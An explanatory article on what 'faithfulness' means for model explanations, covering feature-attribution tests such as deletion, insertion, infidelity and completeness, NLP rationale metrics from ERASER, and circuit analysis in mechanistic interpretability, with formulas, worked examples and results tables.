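# What "faithfulness" means in feature attribution, NLP rationales and mechanistic interpretability

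## What a claim of faithfulness says

In machine learning, an explanation of a model's output is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model produced that output. The issue arises mostly with neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training. A person can follow a small decision tree's prediction by reading the rule at each branch. Nobody can do that with the raw numbers of a large network, so researchers have built methods that explain a trained model's outputs in terms people can understand.

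*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) surveys more than 110 explanation methods in natural language processing (NLP). It distinguishes why a model makes a prediction from what information the model encodes. A translation system may encode a sentence's grammar without using it to translate, so an explanation of its output has to identify what the output depended on, not just what the network encodes.

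### Three forms of explanation

A feature attribution gives each part of the input (each "feature") an importance value. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. The attribution might give −0.30 to the applicant's existing debt, −0.10 to a short credit history and +0.05 to income, where a negative value counts against approval. US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the refusal, and researchers have proposed using explanation methods to generate them (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*). For an image, the features are pixels, and the attribution becomes a heat map called a saliency map.

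A rationale is a set of input words offered as the reason for a prediction. If a model labels the film review "This movie is great. I love it." as positive, a rationale could be the words "great" and "love". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven datasets, including one of film reviews, in which human annotators marked the passages that support each answer. Some systems instead write a sentence of justification, called a free-text rationale.

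A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components and connections said to carry out a task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for circuits as they try to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network. The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word position to another. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. The loan and film-review explanations each account for one output on one input, whereas this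 circuit is meant to cover a whole family of sentences.

### Faithful and plausible

The three fields share an informal definition of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an interpretation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". Shanklin and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The difference between reasoning and behaviour matters because two different computations can give the same answers. Anyone who can run a model can observe its behaviour by altering the inputs and recording the answers, but its reasoning process, if the phrase means anything definite for a neural network, lies in the computation between input and output.

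Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is true of the model. An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both.

Lyu and colleagues illustrate the difference between a faithful explanation and a convincing one with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. If someone asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the model's explanation, it would look entirely reasonable but have nothing to do with the model.

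Plausible but unfaithful explanations are dangerous because people act on them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. They also show why people's success with an explanation is poor evidence that it is faithful. A system could highlight random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it, since the more sensible-looking highlights coincide with correct answers, but none of the highlights would be a true account of what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation.

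"Faithfulness" also has a separate meaning that does not apply below. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) call a summary faithful when its source document supports it. Some researchers use the word in the same way for citations, but Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call that property correctness in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

### Remove something and watch the score

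Nobody can look up a model's true reasons, so all three fields test faithfulness indirectly, using the same basic experiment. The researcher removes something and measures the change in the model score, which is typically the probability the model gives to its original answer. For the film review, the researcher deletes "great" and "love" and measures how far the probability of "positive" falls. For the loan, the researcher replaces the debt figure with a neutral value. For the circuit, Wang and colleagues removed information inside the network. They replaced the outputs of attention heads with their average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is who. Replacing an internal activation to remove its information is called ablation.

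The experiment can remove the part that the explanation singles out and check whether the answer gets worse, which tests whether the part was needed. It can also remove everything else and check whether the answer stays the same, which tests whether the part was enough. Philosophers and statisticians call these properties necessity and sufficiency, and researchers who study rationales call their own versions comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

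A part can pass one test and fail the other. In the film review, "great" or "love" alone would probably be enough for a positive label, but neither is needed, because deleting one leaves the other in place. In "The film was not bad", the word "not" is needed, because deleting it should flip the label, but a review consisting only of "not" would give a model very little information.

Networks have the same kind of redundancy internally. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that copy the right name to the output only when the heads that normally do so are ablated. A researcher who ablated the usual heads and saw a modest drop in performance could wrongly conclude that they hardly mattered.

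Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, measured how much the results of the two tests differ. They gave eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families 100 invented client profiles, each with 18 fields such as age, goals and assets. They asked each model to choose one of 13 financial advisors and name the three fields that most influenced the choice. To score a field's necessity, they swapped its value for the most different valid one and counted how often the choice changed. To score its sufficiency, they kept that field, marked the other 17 as unknown, and counted how often the original choice came back. They then ranked the three named fields by each score. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 across models (1 means identical order). In a second task, rating the risk of a user's request, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.87.

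Some of that disagreement probably comes from the interventions. A profile with 17 of its 18 fields blank is a much stranger input than a profile with one altered field. Necessity scores also fell when Pawar and colleagues replaced a field's value with a similar one instead of a contrasting one. Still, the order of a list of "the factors that mattered" can change with the test.

An explanation can easily pass both tests if it is allowed to be large. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) observes that the full model is technically both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. A rationale that contains every word of the input also passes both tests. The tests are therefore informative only when combined with a preference for small explanations.

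Methods for finding circuits often include only one of two tests, sufficiency or necessity, and leave the other to a follow-up experiment. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent the difference between living and non-living things, used a procedure that finds connections sufficient to recover performance on the task. A separate experiment then removed the highest-ranked connections from the intact model. Removing only 20 lowered the study's score for task performance to below 0.1 in every model, and removing other sets of 20 did no comparable damage. The first procedure alone would have shown only that the connections were sufficient.

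Researchers use "sufficient" and "necessary" in different ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a set of components "sufficient" when changing them is enough to shift the model's output on average. It reserves "necessary" for the stronger claim that, on a specific input, the output would have been different without them. For Pawar and colleagues, if changing a part changes the output, that is evidence that the part is necessary. The same kind of experiment can therefore be described as showing sufficiency or necessity, so it is safer to check what a researcher changed and what happened than to rely on the label.

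### A common word without a common definition

In 2020 Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed how NLP researchers were evaluating faithfulness and found no consistent formal definition. Researchers had introduced tests for properties they thought a good explanation should have, and the resulting working definitions were ad hoc, often unique to one paper and "inconsistent with each other". Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind these tests, mostly unstated. The first is that two models make the same decisions only if they reason the same way. The second is that a model treats similar inputs alike only if it reasons about them alike, so their explanations should be similar too. The third, which tests that remove parts of the input rely on, is that some parts matter more than others and that each contributes independently. The "great" and "love" example violates this third assumption,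 since how much one word matters depends on whether the other is present.

They also noticed that researchers used the tests mainly to prove explanation methods unfaithful by counterexample. Because an explanation simplifies, some input will always expose a mismatch, so every method fails a yes-or-no standard. They called for a graded standard to judge when a method is faithful enough to be useful.

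Four years later Lyu and colleagues still called the usual definition "only a loose description". They found that researchers typically committed to a single test and that results from different studies were often incompatible. The meaning varies even within mechanistic interpretability. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it can perform the task as well as the whole model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, uses "attribution faithfulness" to mean that the scores given to components match their causal effects, and it puts necessity and sufficiency under another heading. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) give a more precise definition. They require that an explanation predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and that the intervention be of a kind that occurred in the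 model's training. They present this as a remedy for earlier work, most of which they describe as informal or as amounting to a particular test.

The best count of how common the problem is comes from Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They searched the abstracts of three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability". Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, then classified 617 of the papers as mainly about explaining models. *Position* dates these papers to 2023 and 2024, although its breakdown by conference includes ICLR 2025. The same model answered 20 true-or-false questions about what each paper claimed to do.

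On average across the conferences, 56% of the papers claimed to test the faithfulness of their explanations experimentally, but only 11% claimed to give a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. At least about 45% therefore claimed to test faithfulness without claiming to give such a definition. The figures were similar for explainability papers at ACL 2025, a language-processing conference, where 55% claimed a faithfulness test and 4% a formal definition.

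These figures rest on labels from a language model, which matched hand-labelling on 22 of 25 randomly drawn pairs of paper and question (88%). A sample that small is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from roughly 70% to 96%, and because there were 20 questions, it gives almost no information about accuracy on any single one. The questions also cover only what papers claim, not the quality of their experiments. The 11% refers to definitions of explainability as a whole, so a paper could specify its faithfulness metric exactly and still count as having no definition. The survey supports the view that the field measures faithfulness far more often than it formally states what an explanation is supposed to achieve, but it does not show that the measurements themselves are vague.

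Moshkovitz and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to people who use these methods. Of 43 respondents, they analysed the 34 who had applied explanation techniques to already trained models. Most of the 34 were academics, and 24 used feature attribution. To check that their explanations were correct, 12 had used a quantitative metric and 15 had compared the explanation with expert knowledge, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument measures plausibility. Another 8 had run no check, of whom 5 assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations and 3 were unsure. Fifteen said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, but 26 of the 34 reported that the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The group is small and self-selected, and people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to reply.

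## Feature attribution: scores should predict what changing the input does

Feature attribution allows the most direct version of the remove-and-watch experiment, because the part to remove is in the input, which anyone can change. An attribution of −0.30 to an applicant's debt implies that the model would have scored the applicant differently if the debt had been different. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare this with how people blame an outcome on a cause by considering what would have happened without it.

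Testing such a claim only requires running the model, so the test works on a decision tree, a neural network or a commercial system that outsiders can reach only over the internet. The result also doesn't depend on which features people expect the model to use. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) point out in *RISE* that researchers had often judged saliency maps by whether they highlighted the object that people had marked in the image. If a classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, an accurate map would highlight the road and score badly by that standard, because the road lies outside the box around the car. An accurate map may even highlight blank space, since a handwritten 3 differs from an 8 by the strokes missing on its left.

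On this view, an attribution is faithful to the extent that its values match how the model responds when the features change. Researchers call this agreement perturbation fidelity and measure it in several ways.

### Tests of the ranking

The oldest family of tests removes features in order of their attributed importance. Sebastian Bach and colleagues began with black-and-white images, flipping the pixels that the map ranked highest, a procedure now known as pixel flipping. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended it to colour photographs. They divided each image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the squares by importance. They then filled the top square with random colours, recorded the model score, moved on to the next square without restoring the last, and stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7% of the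 image. Their summary figure is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the original image, $x^{(k)}$ is the image after removing $k$ squares, $f$ is the model score, $L$ is the number of steps and the angle brackets denote an average over images. If three removals take the score from 0.9 to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the AOPC for that image is (0 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.425. A map that ranks the influential squares first makes the score drop earlier, which gives a higher AOPC.

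Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map on 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network while preserving its total, did best on all three. Maps based on the gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change in each pixel, did worse than a random order on one dataset. Samek and colleagues argue that the gradient shows which small changes would make an image look more or less like a car to the model, which is slightly different from showing what in the image counts as evidence for a car.

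*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) also computes AOPC with the least relevant pixels removed first. If the map is good, the model's score should then stay nearly unchanged for as long as possible.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests that most image researchers now use. Deletion measures how much the model needed the highlighted pixels. The researcher sets pixels to a constant value in batches, most important first, until none of the original image remains, and plots the model's probability for its original answer against the fraction of pixels removed. The deletion score is the area under that curve, and lower is better. Insertion measures how close the highlighted pixels come to being enough for that answer. The researcher starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in order of importance. The insertion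 score is also the area under the curve, but higher is better.

The insertion test starts from a blurred canvas because restoring an oval patch of pixels onto a plain one creates sharp edges, which may lead the classifier to label it a balloon. The deletion test uses a plain filler because blurring a small region removes too little. A good classifier fills in the missing detail from the surroundings. In the original experiment, which used the ResNet50 network on ImageNet photographs, the new RISE method scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, against 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM, a widely used method based on gradients.

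*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that the deletion test favours sharp maps, which concentrate on a few regions and make the score drop quickly, whereas the insertion test favours spread-out maps, which restore more secondary information early on. It recommends deletion on the grounds that the altered images stay closer to the original. A method can therefore rank high on one test and low on the other because of how diffuse its maps are.

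### Tests of the size

All of these tests use only the order of the features, so multiplying every value in a map by ten, or squaring all the positive ones, would not change the AOPC, deletion or insertion scores. The value −0.30 in the loan example appears to carry more information than a rank, and other tests check whether it does.

Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define faithfulness as a correlation. The researcher fixes a number of features, draws many random subsets of that size, and records two things for each subset $S$: the sum of its attributions, and the drop in the output when its features take baseline values, such as zero or the average of the training data. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two lists:

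$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_{S}\left( \sum_{i \in S} g_i,\; f(x) - f(x_{S \to \bar{x}}) \right)$$

Here $g_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$, and $x_{S \to \bar{x}}$ is the input with the features in $S$ set to the baseline $\bar{x}$. There are usually far too many subsets to test, and Bhatt and colleagues warn that testing only a sample may give an inaccurate estimate.

A correlation still ignores the overall scale of the values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a stricter measure, infidelity, which is the expected squared gap between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

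$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\left[\left( I^{\top}\phi - \left( f(x) - f(x - I) \right) \right)^2\right]$$

The vector $I$ lists how much the researcher subtracts from each feature, and $\phi$ is the attribution. The predicted change is $I^{\top}\phi$, the sum of each subtraction times its feature's attribution. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exact.

In this formula the attribution is a rate, the effect per unit of change, rather than a total. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the difference with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The rates are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more in the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the contributions are $105,000 and $10,000,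 so the first matters far more. Both attributions are correct, but they rank the investments in opposite orders, so anyone comparing methods has to know which kind each one produces.

Yeh and colleagues leave the choice of $I$ open. It can move the whole input to a baseline, move random subsets of it there, or add noise. For images, they suggest blanking whole squares, because when only a few scattered pixels are removed, the surrounding ones reveal most of the missing information. The choice of $I$ largely determines which method scores best. They prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the attribution with the least infidelity is the gradient. For complete removal of one feature at a time, it is the score drop from that removal, known as occlusion. For one distribution over subsets, it is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages a feature's effect over all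 the orders in which features could be added. A claim that a method has the lowest infidelity therefore means little unless the researcher states which changes the test covered.

A small example shows how much the tests' results can differ. Suppose an image has three regions and the model score is 0.9. Removing each region on its own lowers the score by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, and the effects add up when several are removed. The table gives the results for four attributions. Infidelity and the correlation are calculated by removing one region at a time.

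| Attribution | AOPC (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Infidelity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 (exact) | 0.425 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4.0, 2.0, 1.0 (ten times too large) | 0.425 | 1.00 | 5.67 |
| 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 (nearly flat) | 0.425 | 0.98 | 0.038 |
| 0.29, 0.30, 0.10 (top two swapped) | 0.375 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

The first three attributions have the same AOPC, although one overstates every effect tenfold and another gives the regions nearly equal scores when the first matters four times as much as the third. The attribution with the swapped order has the worst AOPC, but its infidelity is about a fifth of the nearly flat one's because its values are closer to the real drops. Whether it is "more faithful" depends on what the user needs. A doctor deciding where to look first on a scan needs the ranking, but someone who wants to know how much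 a lower debt figure would have helped needs the sizes of the effects.

Shanklin and colleagues sort eight published tests along similar lines. They put infidelity and faithfulness correlation in a group that compares attribution values with score changes, and AOPC and insertion in a group that tests whether the selected features have the expected effect. Faithfulness correlation only partly fits either group, since it uses the relative sizes of the values but ignores their scale.

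### Completeness

Some researchers have tried to secure faithfulness by proof as well as by measurement. They state a property that any good method should have, call it an axiom, and show mathematically that their method has it. The best-known axiom of this kind is completeness:

$$\sum_{i} a_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness requires the attributions $a_i$ to add up to the model's output for the input $x$ minus its output for a baseline $x'$, such as a black image. In the loan example, the values −0.30, −0.10 and +0.05 add up to −0.35, so they are complete if the model gives, say, 0.70 to the reference applicant and 0.35 to this one.

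*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) argues that completeness gives meaning to an attribution's magnitude and sign, since a score of −0.30 is then a share of a definite total. Sundararajan and colleagues describe completeness as a sanity check on the accounting, useful when the output itself matters, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums. Banks can also use it to explain why they refused an applicant. Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at Wells Fargo that divides the gap between a rejected applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among factors such as credit history, then lists the factors with the largest shares as the reasons for refusal.

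The axiom constrains only the total. The values −0.05, −0.10 and −0.20 also add up to −0.35 and would lead the applicant to fix a different problem. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which two methods satisfy the axiom but disagree. The model's output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is 0 and 0, and the input is 1 and 3, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input and credits the whole rise to the first number, which limits the output. A Shapley method credits half to each number. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Adding up the gradients along any smooth path from the baseline to the input on which no feature reverses direction gives a complete attribution, so there are infinitely many complete attributions.

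Yeh and colleagues prove that completeness is equivalent to zero infidelity when the only change tested is replacing the entire input with the baseline. A complete attribution has therefore passed one test of its scores' total, but that test cannot distinguish one feature from another because it replaces them all at once. Tomsett and colleagues add that a map with the same value at every pixel can satisfy several popular axioms, including one that fixes the total, while containing no information about which pixels matter.

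Sundararajan and colleagues relied on axioms because no experimental test they could think of could separate three explanations of a bad result: a poor attribution method, a badly behaved model, and an artefact of altering the input. Tomsett and colleagues reply that fidelity depends on the particular model and data, so nobody can establish it by proof alone. Their uniform-map example is hard to rebut, because a proof can rule out methods that fail to account for part of the output but cannot show that a remaining method divides the output correctly among the input features.

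### What the tests take for granted

The experimental tests also assume that the altered input is a fair one to give the model. But a photograph with a hundred squares of coloured noise is unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may fall for that reason alone. Some researchers retrain the model on altered images to get around this.

Tests that sum attributions also assume that effects roughly add up. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods* formalizes this assumption as sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any $n$ features to sum to the change in output from removing them together. Completeness is the case where $n$ is the total number of features. The paper proves that none of the methods it compares can satisfy sensitivity-n for every $n$ unless the model behaves linearly, because one number per feature cannot represent interactions.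 In the film review, deleting either "great" or "love" has a small effect but deleting both has a large one, so no pair of scores can match the individual effects and also sum to the joint effect.

In one experiment on a handwritten zero, the pixels that occlusion ranked highest changed the model's score faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, those chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect. Occlusion measures each pixel alone, so it is worse than integrated gradients at detecting pixels that matter only in groups. In a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave nearly the same results because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

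An attribution also explains the model's output for only one input. Samek and colleagues give the example of a bicycle. Wheels and handlebars may usually identify one, but when they are hidden in a photograph, a model that still recognizes the bicycle must have relied on something else, perhaps the cyclist. But published faithfulness scores are averages over hundreds or thousands of inputs, so they rate a method rather than any particular explanation. Tomsett and colleagues argue that people who act on individual decisions need ratings of individual explanations, and they found the usual measures statistically unreliable at that level.

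These tests use only the model's outputs, so they work on any model but don't show what happens inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that attributions should not depend on internal design at all. The tests also don't cover the world outside the model. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn against reading attributions as causal effects, because that reading is valid only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. An attribution may correctly predict the score when someone edits the debt column, but an applicant who actually pays off a loan will also change the savings column.

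### How researchers use the tests now

In 2026 papers on image and vision-language models, "faithfulness" often means some combination of deletion and insertion. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports the insertion score minus the deletion score. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes an image's 196 patches one by one, once starting with the most important and once starting with the least important, and subtracts the area under the first curve from the area under the second. On ImageNet its new method, BiCAM, beats the closest competitor by 0.382 to 0.369. That lead comes entirely from the least-important-first order. When the most important patches go first, the competitor is marginally better, at 0.161 against 0.165, where lower is better. BiCAM is therefore better at identifying the patches that don't matter but no better at identifying those that do, which can't be seen from the combined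 score.

Models that write answers require a different score. *Saliency-R1* (2026) tests Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that takes images and produces text, by tracking the likelihood it assigns to its own original response. The paper rescales that likelihood between its values for a blank image and the intact one, and records it after altering 5%, 15% and 30% of the pixels. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) runs insertion and deletion for eight attribution methods, separating questions that a model answered correctly from those it answered incorrectly. It concludes that its own method's advantage does not depend on the model being right, which is desirable in a measure of faithfulness.

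Raw scores also depend on the model's initial confidence, since a curve that starts high has more area under it. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of networks with most of their weights removed, shows that the choice of correction can change the result. It subtracts a random map's score on the same image and averages the difference over 2,000 images. By this measure, training the reduced networks to imitate a larger one improved their insertion scores by 0.05 with 70% of the weights removed and by 0.03 with 90% removed. Dividing the insertion score by the model's confidence instead made the same networks score worse than the original.

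A study of breast scans gives a fuller picture of one evaluation. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to sort MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They then tested seven saliency methods on 116 held-out scans. They removed image patches in steps of 5% by blocking them from the network's attention computation, so that it did not process them at all, and measured the area under the confidence curve. Five of the methods explain a particular class, and these were their results, with 95% confidence intervals (GMAR is the better-scoring of two variants):

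| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.512 (0.479–0.546) | 0.505 (0.471–0.539) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 (0.314–0.358) | 0.637 (0.605–0.669) |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.336 (0.318–0.355) | 0.621 (0.591–0.652) |
| HiResCAM | 0.417 (0.390–0.444) | 0.583 (0.546–0.619) |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 (0.394–0.430) | 0.525 (0.486–0.564) |
| GMAR | 0.445 (0.413–0.476) | 0.531 (0.493–0.569) |

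Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout clearly beat a random order on both tests. Grad-SAM and GMAR beat it on deletion, but their insertion intervals overlap with the random one, so the evidence that their highlighted patches are enough to restore the model's confidence is weak. The methods share the same scans, so a paired comparison might still find a small difference. The order of the top methods also depends on how the test is run. Over the first 30% of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout scores slightly better than Grad-CAM (0.110 to 0.117, where lower is better), and the ranking shifted again when Poolpol and colleagues painted over patches instead of blocking them.

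The classifier was right only 57% of the time, but that does not count against the maps, which are supposed to show what the model relied on, whether or not it was medically sensible. Most of the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant example, yet their scores differed widely, so a radiologist could not have picked out the faithful ones by eye. The class a map explains also matters. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three possible diagnoses, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order.

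## NLP rationales: the chosen words should be needed and enough

NLP researchers have often preferred rationales to attributions, partly because a short phrase is easier to read than a column of numbers. A rationale is also text, so a researcher can give it to the model and check whether the prediction stays the same.

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built a system around this idea and trained it to predict star ratings from beer reviews. One network, the generator, reads a review and selects some of its words. Another network, the encoder, receives only the selected words and predicts the ratings. For a beer that got five stars for its look, the right selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". The training data contained no marked words, only ratings, and the two networks learned together by minimising one cost:

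$$\lVert \text{enc}(z, x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $x$ is the review, $y$ is the true rating, $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\text{enc}(z,x)$ is the encoder's prediction from the selected words. The first term is the prediction error. The second adds a penalty for each selected word, and the third adds a penalty each time a selection starts or stops, which favours whole phrases.

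When the system explained its ratings for appearance, 96% of the words it selected came from sentences that people had marked as being about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention-based model and 38% for a simpler classifier. These figures measure agreement with people, so they are evidence of plausibility. The design ties the selected words to the model's own prediction, because the encoder never receives the other words. But the training objective rewards only a selection that is short and enough for the prediction. If a reviewer praises the colour twice, the generator can select one phrase and ignore the other, even though either would have produced the rating.

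### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The ERASER benchmark made this gap measurable. DeYoung and colleagues adapted two tests from earlier work that apply to any text classifier, including one that reads the whole input. Let $x$ be the text, $r$ the rationale, $x \setminus r$ the text with the rationale deleted, and $f$ the probability of the class that the model originally predicted:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r)$$

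$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r)$$

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's confidence drops a lot when the rationale is removed, and low sufficiency, meaning that its confidence drops little when the rationale is its only input. The second name is confusing, since a low sufficiency score means the words are sufficient.

Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the ending is moving" a 0.90 probability of being positive. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

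| Rationale | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| but | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| superb, moving | 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.65 | −0.03 |
| plot, ending | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| every word | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

A researcher who ran only the sufficiency test would accept "superb" and miss that "moving" supports the same prediction. The comprehensiveness test alone would rank "but" well above "superb", although "but" by itself gives the classifier no information. Of the short rationales, only "superb, moving" does well on both tests. Its sufficiency is slightly negative because the classifier assigns its prediction a higher probability once the complaint about the plot is gone. The full sentence has perfect sufficiency by definition,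 but not the best comprehensiveness. Deleting everything returns the classifier to its default output of 0.50, whereas deleting only the praise leaves the complaint, which pushes the output lower.

Neither formula penalises length, so a fair comparison has to fix it. Many methods give each word a score without choosing a set, and for these DeYoung and colleagues take the top-scoring words, as many as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. Since any single cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, they also average over several. They rank the text's tokens (words or fragments of words) by importance, take the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn, and compute

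$$\frac{1}{|B|+1} \sum_{k=0}^{|B|} \left( f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k) \right)$$

where $B$ is the set of cut-offs and $r_k$ contains the tokens up to cut-off $k$. This is the AOPC from the image tests, with tokens in place of squares of pixels, and DeYoung and colleagues average sufficiency in the same way. If the five deletions lower an invented score of 0.90 by 0.05, 0.20, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the result is 1.75 / 6, or about 0.29, counting the intact text as a step with no drop. The percentages suit long documents better than short ones. In one ERASER dataset the average input has 16 tokens, so the two smallest cut-offs each come to less than one token.

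The benchmark's first results include a random ranking for comparison. The table shows two of the seven datasets: film reviews, and FEVER, in which the model checks a claim against source texts. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of a text and fits a simple model to the results. Human agreement is measured by the area under a precision-recall curve, which is higher when the method gives high scores to the words that people marked.

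| Dataset and method | Human agreement | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews: gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| Film reviews: LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews: random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| FEVER: attention weights | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| FEVER: gradient | 0.232 | 0.059 | 0.136 |
| FEVER: LIME | 0.291 | 0.212 | 0.014 |
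| FEVER: random | 0.244 | 0.034 | 0.122 |

On film reviews the method that agreed best with people had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three, which is the split between plausible and faithful that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. On FEVER, attention weights did about as well as a random ranking. (Whether attention weights can explain predictions at all is a long-running dispute.)

The scores also depend on the model being explained. On a dataset of medical trial reports, where the classifier was poor, its confidence rose when it was given only the selected words, even if they were selected at random. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and colleagues, 2020) proposes correcting the metrics for the model's baseline performance, and uses curves of the scores to detect irrelevant and redundant words in a rationale. Texts with words removed also differ from the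 model's training data, which can inflate the scores. DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and offered their two tests as a starting point.

### Faithful by construction

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are measured on a finished model, but NLP researchers also call a system "faithful" because of how it is built. In Lei and colleagues' system, a word that the generator leaves out cannot affect the encoder's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues treat systems of this type as inherently faithful, so they skip the two tests and report only how well the systems' rationales match the human ones.

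Training a generator and an encoder together is hard because each word is either selected or not, which leaves the generator no smooth gradient to learn from. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoid this problem with FRESH, a method that splits the work into separate stages. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and use it only to score words, for instance by its gradients or attention weights. An extractor then keeps the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous passage, up to a fixed share of the text (between 10% and 30%, depending on the dataset). Finally, they train a separate classifier whose only input is these extracts. This classifier predicted better than the jointly trained systems.

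No word outside the extract can influence the final classifier, however complicated that classifier is. This guarantee holds for every input and needs no experiment. The design also avoids the problem of broken text, because the final classifier was trained on extracts.

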